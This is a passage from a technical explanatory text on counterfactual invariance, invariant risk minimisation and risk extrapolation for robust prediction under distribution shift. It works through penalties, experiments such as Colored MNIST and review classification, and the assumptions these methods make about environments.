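Veitch and colleagues turn each condition into a penalty. They use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two probability distributions that is zero when the distributions are the same and that can be estimated from samples. For binary $Y$ and $Z$, the penalty for plain dependence is

$$\mathrm{MMD}\big(P(f(X) \mid Z=0),\; P(f(X) \mid Z=1)\big)$$

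and the penalty for dependence given the label is

$$\sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P(f(X) \mid Z=0, Y=y),\; P(f(X) \mid Z=1, Y=y)\big)$$

Training minimises the usual loss plus one of these penalties, weighted by $\lambda$. The model needs $Z$ only during training. Comparing distributions separately for each label is simple when there are few labels. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) offers a more general measure of conditional dependence that does not rely on splitting the data by label.

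In the anti-causal graph, the wrong penalty can make training reject a perfect predictor. Suppose $Y$ and $Z$ are binary, each equals 1 in half of all cases, and they agree in 82% of cases. Suppose also that the text reveals the label completely, so that the perfect predictor $f = Y$ is possible. This predictor is constant among examples with the same label, so it is independent of $Z$ given $Y$, and the conditional penalty is zero. But it outputs 1 for 82% of the examples with $Z=1$ and for 18% of those with $Z=0$, so the plain penalty is positive. If that penalty is strong enough, training will reject $f$.

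Here, a penalty that enforces $f(X) \perp Z$ rewards the model for using $Z$, which the penalty was meant to prevent. A predictor that uses only information about $Y$ satisfies the condition only if its output is unrelated to $Y$, which limits its accuracy to 50%. A predictor that also uses $Z$ can reach 68%, the most that the condition allows. It classifies every example with $Z=0$ correctly and, among examples with $Z=1$, outputs 1 only for 18 of every 82 whose label is 1, so that it outputs 1 equally often in both groups.

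### Experiments on reviews and sentence pairs

Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties on BERT, a language model that they trained further for each task. In one experiment, the model predicted whether Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery had a high or low star rating. They flipped a coin $Z$ for each review and added a suffix to common words depending on the result, so that "the" became "thexxxxx" or "theyyyyy". They then resampled the reviews so that $Y$ and $Z$ agreed in only 30% of cases, which made the suffix a shortcut. Swapping the suffixes produces exact counterfactuals. Reviewers write the text to explain their rating, so the graph is anti-causal and the conditional penalty should be the right one. With this penalty, the swap changed the predicted label in as few as 1.4% of reviews, with little effect on accuracy. With the plain penalty, the lowest rate was 2.8%, and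 models with low sensitivity to the swap had very low accuracy.

Two further tasks used natural text from product reviews, and the star rating stood in for sentiment $Z$. In the anti-causal task, the model predicted whether the product was tagged "Clothing". In the other, it predicted whether readers had found the review helpful. Veitch and colleagues swapped positive and negative adjectives to imitate a change of sentiment. The matching penalty made predictions less sensitive to the swap in both tasks. The plain penalty made them more sensitive in the anti-causal task, which the arithmetic above suggests can happen.

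The matching penalty also helped when the link between sentiment and label changed. The two agreed in 30% of training cases, and on test data where they agreed in 80%, the unpenalised helpfulness model did worse than chance. Models with the matching penalty did much better on that test data, but were somewhat less accurate on data like the training data because they no longer used the shortcut. Veitch and colleagues created the correlation in the helpfulness data artificially, by requiring different numbers of votes for positive and negative reviews, which strictly makes sentiment a cause of the label. The plain condition still applies because the part of the text that sentiment does not affect remains independent of sentiment.

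Their last test used a natural shortcut. In MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the model must decide whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. Pairs whose second sentence contains a word such as "not" are much more likely to be contradictions. Annotators wrote the second sentence to fit a given label, so the graph is anti-causal. The conditional penalty greatly raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and negation and only slightly lowered overall accuracy, while the plain penalty did no better than ordinary training.

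### What invariance buys, and what the penalty leaves open

Veitch and colleagues also consider new environments that share the training data's causal graph and label frequencies, and differ only in the confounding or selection that links $Y$ and $Z$. They prove that in the anti-causal case, the counterfactually invariant predictor that is most accurate on training data from a single environment is also the most accurate such predictor in all of these environments. When the features cause the label, the result requires a purely spurious association and, if confounding links $Y$ and $Z$, the effects of $X_Z^{\perp}$ and the confounder on the label must also be additive.

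A predictor that is not invariant may still do better everywhere. Suppose the input is a single bit that equals 1 only when $Y$ and $Z$ are both 1. Changing $Z$ can change this bit, so an invariant predictor must ignore it and output a constant, even though the label is 1 whenever the bit is 1, in every environment. If the association is purely spurious, the invariant predictor loses no such information, and it has the lowest worst-case risk provided that each value of $Z$ occurs with more than one label.

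A more serious difficulty is that the independence conditions do not guarantee invariance. Suppose an input bit equals $Z$ when a hidden fair coin lands heads and the opposite of $Z$ when it lands tails. If a model outputs this bit, its predictions are independent of $Z$, since half of them are 1 whatever the value of $Z$, but changing $Z$ would reverse every prediction. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves that no set of independences limits how often a change in $Z$ would alter a binary prediction that is not constant.

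Fawkes and Evans also show that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only counterfactually invariant functions are those whose inputs do not causally depend on $Z$. If $Z$ affects every input variable, only constant predictors are invariant. Here, "almost all" means that the exceptions have probability zero when the model's probabilities are picked at random from a continuous range. Real mechanisms may well be exceptions. In the review experiment, $Z$ changes the suffix on the word "the", but the researchers built the data so that a function that ignores the suffix is still invariant. The measured 1.4% is therefore good evidence that the conditional penalty worked on those reviews, but the independence alone would not have established this.

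Designers who can produce counterfactual inputs can enforce invariance directly. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) does this for images with a known causal graph. It generates a version of the image under an intervention on an effect, predicts the cause from that version, and penalises any change in the prediction. The method depends on the generator altering the right things. Changing a bird's colour, for instance, may turn it into another species.

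### Several shifts at once

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, extend the argument to datasets with several attributes the model should ignore. They assume that some unobserved stable features cause the label, and distinguish four kinds of shift by how an attribute relates to the label. Their *causal*, *confounded* and *selected* shifts correspond to the anti-causal, common-cause and selection graphs, so in a causal shift the label causes the attribute. In an *independent* shift, the attribute and label are unrelated, and only the attribute's distribution changes.

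The stable features are independent of a confounded attribute, but generally not once the label is held fixed. They are independent of causal and selected attributes when the label is held fixed, but generally not otherwise. No single independence condition holds for all four shifts, so Kaur and colleagues conclude that any method that always imposes the same one will fail on some dataset, even a dataset with only one attribute. They use this to explain why, in benchmark studies, methods that did well on one kind of shift did badly on another. In their own simulations, imposing independence conditional on the label worked better under causal and selected shifts, while imposing unconditional independence worked better under confounded shifts.

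In their method, Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM), the user specifies how each attribute relates to the label. CACM then derives the matching constraint for each attribute and adds up the MMD penalties. They tested it on three image datasets that they modified to contain two shifts at once. In the MNIST version, the model sorts handwritten digits into two classes. Colour agrees with the class in 90% of cases in the first training environment, where the digits are rotated by 15 degrees, and in 80% in the second, where they are rotated by 60 degrees. In the test environment, the agreement is 10% and the rotation is 90 degrees. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so no model can be expected to exceed 75% accuracy. Small NORB contains photographs of toys, with lighting as the causal attribute and viewing angle as the independent one. For Waterbirds, Kaur and colleagues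 added darkness or rain to the pictures, and the accuracy figures are for the worst-performing combination of bird and background.

| Dataset and shift | ERM | Best of 14 other methods | CACM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, colour | 30.9% | 50.0% | 70.4% |
| MNIST, rotation | 61.9% | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| MNIST, both | 25.2% | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Small NORB, lighting | 65.5% | 66.7% | 85.4% |
| Small NORB, angle | 78.6% | 80.4% | 80.5% |
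| Small NORB, both | 64.0% | 64.2% | 69.6% |
| Waterbirds, background | 66.0% | 78.5% | 84.5% |
| Waterbirds, background and weather | 37.0% | 64.7% | 70.5% |

Some of this advantage comes from extra information. On MNIST and small NORB, CACM received the colour or lighting of each training image and the other methods did not. When all methods had the same information, CACM had no clear lead on rotation or angle alone, but it led on the original Waterbirds. The tuning data also came from the test distribution, which designers would not normally have. With both shifts on MNIST, CACM was only slightly better than guessing.

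Comparing constraints is more informative, because the information used stays the same. For lighting in small NORB, Kaur and colleagues obtained 72.7% accuracy with unconditional independence, 79.7% with independence given the label, and 85.4% with independence given both the label and the environment. The environment matters because each environment contains different toys, so the stable features differ between environments. When they specified lighting as the independent attribute and angle as the causal one, CACM's accuracy on the double shift fell from 69.6% to 65.1%, about the same as with ordinary training.

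### Choosing among candidate attributes

CACM needs a list of the attributes to ignore, but a hospital may record dozens of variables without knowing which of them affect its images in ways a model could use. Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, propose a way to choose the attributes for anti-causal problems, such as detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. A relevant attribute must be connected to both the label and the image, as camera quality may be. High sugar intake can cause the disease but probably does not alter the retina in any other way, so it creates no shortcut to remove.

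The method first tests whether each attribute is independent of the label given all the other attributes, and discards those that are. For the rest, it trains a network on half of the data to predict the attributes from the image. On the other half, it tests whether the network's output still depends on each attribute given the label and the other attributes, and keeps the attribute if it does. It tests the network's output instead of the raw image because independence tests lose power when the data have many dimensions. On a version of Waterbirds with 12 recorded attributes, of which only the background and an artificial camera mark affected the image, the method found exactly those two in all ten runs. With raw images, the same tests found both in only one run.

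Zheng and Makar then reweight the training data to remove the correlation between the label and the chosen attributes. Each example gets the weight

$$\frac{P(y)\,P(z)}{P(y,z)}$$

When $Y$ and $Z$ agree in 82% of examples, weighting matching pairs by about 0.61 and mismatched pairs by about 2.78 makes $Y$ and $Z$ independent. The perfect predictor $f = Y$ is then also independent of $Z$, so a plain independence penalty no longer excludes it. Zheng and Makar add such a penalty because reweighting alone gives unstable results in small samples. The weights are defined only if every combination of label and attribute occurs in the data.

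Their model did better than the alternatives on Waterbirds with the correlations reversed. The evidence is weaker on retinal images with an artificial camera mark. With the correlation reversed, the model's AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.69 for ordinary training, a gap only slightly larger than the standard error of 0.026.

### When the attribute causes the label

All of these penalties assume that the attribute is not a cause of the label. If it is, as body mass index is for some heart conditions, Blaas and colleagues argue that the model should receive it as an input. Bayes' rule shows why:

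$$P(Y \mid X, Z) \propto P(X \mid Y, Z)\,P(Y \mid Z)$$

Both factors on the right describe causal mechanisms, and neither changes when $Z$ becomes more or less common, so a predictor that uses both $X$ and $Z$ stays correct. The overall frequency of the disease does change, although the invariance methods assume it is constant. In the simulation where ignoring the covariate was most harmful, an invariance penalty did not make the predictor robust either.

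Blaas and colleagues trained a network on PTB-XL, a collection of 21,837 real ECG recordings, with the patient's age as the attribute. They then raised the share of test patients over 74 from 25% to as much as 90%. Including age brought slight and inconsistent gains across four groups of heart conditions, and did no harm. To check which graph applies, Blaas and colleagues suggest using counts to see whether $P(Y \mid Z)$ is the same in the old and new populations. It was roughly the same in their data, as expected, because they had created the new populations by resampling patients by age.

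### What designers have to know

Designers must name the attribute, because a penalty on one shortcut does nothing about others that nobody has recorded. They must also measure it, or at least a proxy for it, such as the star rating for sentiment. For some attributes, the counterfactual itself is unclear. In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) ask whether a Black defendant, had he been White, would have had different parents, another neighbourhood or another school.

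Finally, designers must place the attribute correctly in the graph. They can test statistically whether it is related to the label, but Kaur and colleagues find that they generally cannot tell from data whether the relation is causal, confounded or selected. The same kind of attribute can also relate to the label differently in different datasets. Kaur and colleagues treat the hospital as unrelated to the label in a collection of tumour slides, but it was strongly related to the label in the pneumonia data. Veitch and colleagues also assume that $Z$ has no common cause with the part of the input it does not affect. If it has one, their penalty discards useful information even when the attribute is classified correctly.

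Sometimes nobody can name $Z$, but the data come from several known environments. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, give the example of a retinopathy model in 11 clinics in Thailand, where room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops all affected the photographs. They assume a hidden confounding shift, in which causal relations are the same in every environment and only the distribution of an unobserved common cause of $Y$ and $Z$ differs. Three families of causal graphs fit this assumption, and each implies a different condition on the representation $\phi(X)$ and the environment $E$.

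If the label causes the features, as in the retinopathy example, the condition is $\phi(X) \perp E \mid Y$. If the features cause the label and a confounder links $Z$ to the label, it is $\phi(X) \perp E$. In the remaining family, the input mixes causes and effects of the label, and the part that $Z$ does not affect consists of the label's direct causes. The condition is then $Y \perp E \mid \phi(X)$, meaning that the representation predicts the label in the same way in every environment. Invariant risk minimisation imposes a weaker form of this condition. Wang and Veitch warn that imposing a condition from the wrong family can increase dependence on $Z$, so designers who record environments still need to know the causal graph, even though they do not need to name the attribute.

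## How invariant risk minimisation works

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a model to compute a representation of the input on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. The idea comes from invariant causal prediction, a statistical method for finding the direct causes of a variable among the columns of a table. IRM learns its variables instead of choosing among given ones, so it can be used on images, but it loses most of the older method's guarantees.

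### Invariant causal prediction

If environments differ only through interventions on variables other than the label, the label's relation to its direct causes stays the same. Peters and colleagues turn this fact into a search. For each set $S$ of measured variables, they ask whether a regression of the label on $S$ works in the same way everywhere. In the faster of their two versions, they fit one regression to the pooled data and look at the residuals, which are the gaps between actual and predicted values. A set passes if statistical tests find no difference between environments in the mean or variance of the residuals. Several sets may pass, so the method returns only the variables that all of them share:

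$$\hat S = \bigcap_{S \text{ passes}} S$$

Users can limit the chance that the test wrongly rejects the true set of direct causes to, say, 5%. If the true set passes, the intersection of all passing sets contains only direct causes. The method therefore has at least a 95% chance of returning only direct causes. Users do not need to know which interventions produced the environments.

The method may also return no variables. Suppose that $X_1$ causes $Y$, that $Y$ causes $X_2$, and that the noise in $Y$ has the same distribution in every environment. If the environments differ in the spread of $X_1$ and in the noise in $X_2$, only the set $\{X_1\}$ passes, so the method returns $X_1$. If they differ only in the noise in $X_2$, the empty set also passes, because $Y$ has the same distribution in every environment, and the intersection is empty. With a single environment, the intersection is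 always empty. Peters and colleagues prove that, for linear models with Gaussian noise, the method finds all the direct causes if each variable except the label has an environment that sets it alone to a value other than its usual mean. In some graphs, a single well-placed intervention is enough.

This approach does not work for photographs. The number of possible sets of variables doubles with each new variable, and an MNIST image of 28 by 28 pixels already has about $10^{236}$ sets of pixels. Peters and colleagues suggest limiting the size of the sets or screening the variables first, which helps with tabular data. But no set of pixels would be the right answer for photographs, since the same pixel shows a cow's leg in one photograph and grass in the next, so a model has to compute the stable feature from the pixels.

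### What makes a predictor invariant

Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the choice of variables with a learned function $\Phi$, the *representation*, and put a classifier $w$ on top of it. The combined predictor, written $w \circ \Phi$, is *invariant* across a set of environments $\mathcal{E}$ if the same $w$ has the lowest possible risk in each of them:

$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for all } e \in \mathcal{E}$$

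For the two most common losses, squared error and cross-entropy, this definition has a simple equivalent. Under either loss, the best prediction for inputs with $\Phi(X) = h$ is the average label among those inputs. One classifier can be optimal in two environments $e$ and $e'$ only if these averages agree,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

for every value $h$ that occurs in both.

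In the example of the two countries, 80% of the pasture pictures show cows in one country and 90% in the other. A representation of the animal's shape gives an invariant predictor, but one that contains only the background does not, because no single probability of a cow given pasture is right in both countries. If the loss only counted errors, however, "pasture means cow" would be the best rule in both, and the background would also give an invariant predictor.

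In the essay *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026), one of IRM's inventors, restates the condition for cross-entropy and unrestricted classifiers as $Y \perp E \mid \Phi(X)$, where $E$ is the environment. For a yes-or-no label, this is the same as requiring equal averages, because the average determines the whole distribution. For a numerical label, equal averages are a weaker requirement because the noise around the average can still differ between environments, which invariant causal prediction does not allow.

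Invariance alone is not enough. A representation that maps every input to the same value gives an invariant predictor whenever the average label is the same everywhere, but it is useless. IRM therefore looks for the most accurate invariant predictor. It minimises the total risk over the training environments $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}$, under the constraint that $w$ is optimal in each of them:

$$\min_{(\Phi,\, w)\ \text{invariant}} \; \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi)$$

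This is a two-level problem because checking the constraint for one candidate $\Phi$ requires finding the best classifier in every environment. Training a neural network involves many thousands of candidates.

### An example with two variables

The first example in the IRM paper shows what the invariant predictor looks like and why other methods miss it. The data come from three equations:

$$X_1 = N_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 = Y + N_2$$

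$X_1$ is thus a cause of $Y$, and $X_2$ is an effect. The noise terms are independent and Gaussian with mean zero. $N_2$ has variance 1, while $N_1$ and $N_Y$ both have variance $\sigma^2$, which is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. Least-squares regression gives these coefficients:

| Variables used | $\sigma^2 = 10$ | $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
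| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on $X_1$ is the same in both environments. $X_2$ is a copy of $Y$ with a fixed amount of noise, so it becomes relatively more reliable as $Y$ varies more, and its coefficient rises.

The invariant rule, $\hat Y = X_1$, is expensive. For any rule $\hat Y = aX_1 + bX_2$, the mean squared error is

$$R = \sigma^2\big[(a+b-1)^2 + (b-1)^2\big] + b^2$$

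The mean squared error is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other for the invariant rule, but less than 1 in both for the regression on both variables. The invariant rule does better only when conditions change.

ERM pools the data and obtains coefficients of about 0.06 and 0.94, so it relies almost entirely on the effect. If $\sigma^2$ falls to 0.1 in a new environment, this rule has an error of 0.88, compared with 0.1 for the invariant rule.

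Training for the worst environment does no better than ERM. The error formula never decreases as $\sigma^2$ grows, so the worst training environment is always the one with $\sigma^2 = 20$. Worst-case training therefore gives the same regression as training on that environment alone, which puts even more weight on $X_2$ than ERM does. Some versions subtract a baseline from each environment's risk so that noisy environments do not dominate. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, such training still amounts to minimising a weighted average of the training risks. In this example, every weighting gives $X_2$ a coefficient between 0.909 and 0.952.

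A third approach, common in domain adaptation, looks for a representation that has the same distribution in every environment. But the variance of $X_1$ doubles from one environment to the other, so this approach rules out the feature that the designer wants. It also rules out every nonzero linear combination of the two features, because the variance of $aX_1 + bX_2$ is $\sigma^2[(a+b)^2 + b^2] + b^2$, which is the same in both environments only if $a$ and $b$ are both zero. Matching distributions also fails if the label's frequency changes. Suppose half the labels are positive in one environment and 90% in another. A classifier that is perfect in the first gives positive outputs for half the cases. If it gives positive outputs equally often in the second, it must misclassify at least 40% of cases there.

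Even invariant causal prediction fails here. The residuals $Y - X_1$ have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the method rejects $\{X_1\}$, along with every other set. IRM accepts $\{X_1\}$ because it compares only the averages.

### From the two-level problem to IRMv1

Arjovsky and colleagues simplify the problem in several steps to make it trainable. They first replace the constraint with a penalty that measures how far $w$ is from optimal in each environment, and multiply it by a weight $\lambda$ that the practitioner has to choose. Exact invariance then holds only in the limit of very large $\lambda$, and at any finite weight the model can trade some invariance for accuracy.

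"Invariant Risk Minimization" derives a formula for the penalty by restricting $w$ to linear functions and the loss to squared error. An obvious candidate, the squared distance between $w$ and the environment's own best classifier, fails in the example. Let the representation be $(X_1, cX_2)$ and let $w = (1, 0)$, so that the predictor uses only $X_1$. The penalty should push $c$ to zero. But in the first environment the best classifier is $(0.091,\ 0.909/c)$, because dividing by $c$ undoes the shrinking of $X_2$. As $c$ approaches zero, the distance grows without limit, and it drops to zero only at $c = 0$ exactly. Gradient descent, which follows the slope downhill, would therefore move $c$ away from zero.

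Arjovsky and colleagues instead measure by how much $w$ violates the equations that define the least-squares solution:

$$\big\| \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^{\top}]\,w - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)Y^e] \big\|^2$$

In the example, the penalty is $100c^2$ in one environment and $400c^2$ in the other, with a smooth minimum at $c = 0$. It is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal among linear classifiers. In general, though, the penalty is not a convex function of the representation, so training can converge to a poor solution, and the result depends on the starting point.

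The new penalty has a loophole. Halving the output of $\Phi$ and doubling $w$ leaves every prediction the same but cuts the penalty to a quarter. The remedy is to fix $w$ in advance and train only $\Phi$. This excludes no predictors, because $\Phi$ can absorb any invertible change to $w$. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that $w$ can even be the single number 1, so that $\Phi(x)$ is simply the prediction. The final step is to notice that the penalty is, up to a constant, the squared gradient of the risk with respect to $w$, which is defined for other losses too. The result is *IRMv1*:

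$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2$$

The gradient measures whether multiplying all predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the risk in environment $e$. In classification, where $\Phi(x)$ is a score that the model converts into a probability, this multiplication makes all the predictions more or less confident.

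For the two-variable example, one can solve for the rules with zero penalty by hand. The rule $aX_1 + bX_2$ has zero penalty in an environment if

$$\sigma^2\,(a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2 - a - 2b) + b^2 = 0$$

This can hold for both $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$ only if $b = 0$ and $a$ is 0 or 1. The risk term is lower for $a = 1$, where the errors in the two environments add up to 30, than for the constant rule ($a = 0$), where they add up to 60. IRMv1 with a large $\lambda$ therefore recovers the causal rule from two environments.

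Because $w$ is fixed, the penalty detects only errors that rescaling the model's output would reduce. A model that always outputs zero has no penalty even if the average label is far from zero, since rescaling zero leaves it unchanged. The risk term rules out this model. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether other non-invariant predictors could score well on both terms, and theorists later showed that some do.

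Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, avoid the restriction to linear classifiers. They give each environment its own classifier and make predictions with the average of these classifiers. The algorithm adjusts the classifiers in turn, each time reducing the risk of the averaged classifier in the corresponding environment. If it reaches a point where no such adjustment helps, the average is optimal in every environment, because changing one classifier can turn the average into any other permitted classifier. The average is then, by definition, an invariant predictor. The proof requires only that sums and multiples of permitted classifiers are also permitted.

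### Colored MNIST

To test IRMv1 on images, Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, flipped a random 25% of the labels, and coloured each digit red or green. The colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Kaur and colleagues kept these percentages when they later made their version of the dataset with rotated digits.

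The flipped labels are essential to the design. They limit a rule based on shape to 75% accuracy in every environment, while a rule based on colour reaches 85% on the pooled training data. Without them, a network could classify nearly all the training images correctly by shape, and ERM would have much less reason to use the colour. These are the accuracies from the original 2019 paper, averaged over ten runs for the trained models:

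| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM (IRMv1) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

ERM mostly learned the colour. Its training accuracy exceeded 85%, the most that colour and shape together allow, so the network must also have memorised some individual images. IRM mostly ignored the colour, although the data was only divided into two environments, with nothing to identify colour as the shortcut. But its accuracy was 3.9 points lower in testing than in training, which suggests that it still used colour somewhat. Plots of its scores also show that it was only approximately invariant, especially for extreme scores, where there are few examples.

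For example, a rule that uses only colour and always gives its answer a probability of 85% is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second, so its gradient is non-zero in both. However, the squared gradients add up to only 0.015, while the rule's cross-entropy, summed over the environments, is 0.28 lower than that of a rule based on shape. The shape rule therefore has a lower IRMv1 objective only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 19.

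The timing of the penalty matters as well as its strength. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) reports that IRM worked best on Colored MNIST when the penalty became strong after about 100 passes through the data. A penalty that was strong from the start pushed the network towards a constant output before it had learned anything useful. If the penalty came too late, the network had already begun to memorise the training images. A network that fits every training example almost perfectly has almost no loss in any environment, so the penalty nearly vanishes whichever features it uses.

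Colored MNIST is also a favourable case for invariance methods. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the shapes and labels have the same distribution in every environment, so penalising dependence between the representation and the environment, given the label, could in principle solve it equally well. The dataset shows that IRM can work, but its shortcut was built to vary between the training environments. Lopez-Paz now calls the evidence that IRM is better than ERM "limited".

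### Risk extrapolation

The main variant of IRM, risk extrapolation (REx), compares the risks themselves. Its simpler version, V-REx, adds the variance of the training risks, multiplied by a weight $\beta$, to their sum:

$$\sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e + \beta\, \mathrm{Var}(R_1, \dots, R_m)$$

On Colored MNIST, a rule based on colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 10% in the other, while a rule based on shape is wrong 25% of the time in both. A large $\beta$ therefore favours the shape rule, even though that rule is wrong more often in both environments.

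*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* derives this idea from worst-case training. Worst-case training protects against every mixture of the training environments, that is, every weighted average of their risks with weights that are not negative and add up to one. A second version of REx, called MM-REx, also allows negative weights down to some limit. With a weight of 8 on the first environment and −7 on the second, the error rate of the colour rule is

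$$8 \times 20\% - 7 \times 10\% = 90\%$$

which is exactly its error rate in the test environment. The same weights leave the shape rule at 25%. MM-REx extends the difference between the training environments to cases more extreme than any in the data, and then trains for the worst of them.

In the experiments, V-REx reached 68.7% accuracy in the test environment and MM-REx 66.1%, about the same as IRM, while ordinary worst-case training reached only 22.3%. The paper notes that some results in this comparison depended on tuning with the test set, which designers cannot do when they do not know where the model will be used.

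REx has an advantage over IRM when the environments also differ in how common different inputs are. If only the mix of inputs changes, and the label depends on the full input in the same way everywhere, then the full input already gives an invariant predictor and IRM has nothing to correct. REx still pushes a model of limited capacity to use that capacity more evenly across environments. V-REx did better than IRM on versions of Colored MNIST with added imbalances in the classes, digits or shades of colour. Both methods were fragile, though. With severe imbalance, none of 340 random settings for IRM did better than chance, while between 2% and 24% of the settings for REx did, depending on the kind of imbalance.

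REx has a corresponding weakness, since it cannot distinguish a bad rule from a noisy environment. In the two-variable example, the causal rule has errors of 10 and 20 because $Y$ itself is noisier in the second environment. By the error formula, the two errors are equal only if $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. A strict form of REx thus returns $\hat Y = X_2$, which has an error of 1 in both environments and relies entirely on the effect. The REx paper derives the same failure when only the noise in $Y$ varies, and confirms it in simulations. The principle is sound when that noise is constant. The paper proves that for linear models, if interventions set each input variable to three different values across the environments, only the causal coefficients give equal risks. The risk is quadratic in the value to which a variable is set, so a wrong coefficient can give the same risk for two values but not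 for three.

### Whether invariant relations are causal

These methods rely on two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that causal relations are invariant, which is true under the conditions described earlier, chiefly that nothing interferes with the label's own mechanism and that no hidden variable affects both the label and its causes. The second is the converse, that a relation is causal if it is invariant across the available environments, which is not true in general.

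If colour agreed with the label in 85% of cases in both training environments of Colored MNIST, it would be an invariant predictor even though it is an effect of the label. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns more generally that a spurious feature can look invariant if the environments do not vary the right factors. Grunenwald and colleagues likewise state that IRM assumes spurious correlations vary across the training environments.

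Given shape and colour as variables in this modified dataset, invariant causal prediction would find that each passes the invariance test on its own. It returns only the variables shared by every set that passes, so here it would return none. IRM would use the colour, because it is designed to find the most accurate invariant predictor. Peters and colleagues' guarantee for invariant causal prediction requires only that the causal set passes the test. IRM users who want a causal predictor also need to assume that a set that passes is causal.

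The converse holds if the environments are varied enough. Arjovsky and colleagues state that a predictor that is invariant under every valid intervention uses only the direct causes of the label. No training set contains every intervention, but for linear models they prove that invariance across a limited number of sufficiently different training environments implies invariance across all the others. The number of environments needed grows with the number of inputs, and they have no such result for neural networks.

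Some philosophers appear to endorse the converse. Lopez-Paz quotes James Woodward, for whom a generalisation describes a causal relationship if and only if it is invariant under some appropriate set of interventions. But Woodward means interventions that change the supposed cause and can affect the outcome only through it. Repainting the digits would be such an intervention. The labels would stay the same, which would show that colour is not causal even if the correlation were 85% in every recorded environment. A move from one hospital or country to another is not guaranteed to be this kind of intervention, so it may not reveal that a feature is non-causal.

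Finding an invariant relationship also does not establish what causes what. Arjovsky and colleagues cite the ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas in every experiment. It is hard to say which of these causes which. They take this as a reason to treat invariance as the main feature of causation, but it could equally suggest that invariance is a broader notion than causation.

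For prediction, a non-causal relation that stays the same wherever the model operates is as useful as a causal one. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* notes that a truly causal model is necessary only for deciding which interventions to make. In some tasks, the input may not contain the causes of the label. The IRM paper ends with a dialogue in which two students disagree about image classification. One argues that the image causes the label, because annotators look at the pixels before producing it. The other reports the view that MNIST is anti-causal, because the writer had a digit in mind first and this caused the strokes. She also gives the example of an X-ray whose label comes from a biopsy of the tumour.

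In anti-causal tasks, where the label causes the image, IRM can reject even the features that designers want. For example, when a disease becomes rarer, a smaller share of patients with a given mark on their X-rays have it, so the mark no longer gives an invariant predictor. Wang and Veitch's condition for such tasks avoids this problem because it holds the label fixed.

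## What invariance objectives assume about environments

IRM and similar objectives find the stable features only if the environments meet several conditions. The label must respond to its causes in the same way in every environment, while the shortcut's relation to the label must vary. There must be enough environments, with enough differences between them and enough examples from each, and they must represent the settings where the model will be used. Lopez-Paz calls IRM "doubly underspecified" because the training data contain only some of the environments and finitely many examples from each. More examples do not make up for missing environments, and IRMv1 can fail even with unlimited data from many environments.

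### A fixed mechanism and a varying shortcut

Suppose two sites collect coloured digits. The digit's shape agrees with the label in 75% of cases at one site and 85% at the other, where the annotators make fewer mistakes. The colour agrees with the label in 80% of cases at both. The average label for a given shape therefore differs between the sites, but the average label for a given colour does not, so IRM discards the shape and keeps the colour. IRM can still work when the noise in a numerical label differs between sites, but a different error rate in a yes-or-no label changes the average label. A shift in an unobserved common cause of the label and its causes can have the same effect.

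The opposite problem arises when the shortcut features relate to the label identically in every environment. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that, for a linear model with Gaussian noise, no amount of data can then identify the stable features. They also trained networks on versions of Colored MNIST. When colour was equally reliable in all training environments, worst-group accuracy was 54% for ERM and 61% for IRM. When its reliability differed by 80 percentage points, accuracy was 76% for ERM and 84% for IRM.

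ERM, which ignores environment labels, gained almost as much as IRM, so the result is weaker evidence for varied environments than it appears. ERM probably gained because a difference of 80 points also weakens the shortcut in the pooled data. With two environments of equal size, colour would agree with the label in only 40% to 60% of all cases. IRM's lead when the environments did not differ must also have another cause, because there were no differences between environments for it to use.

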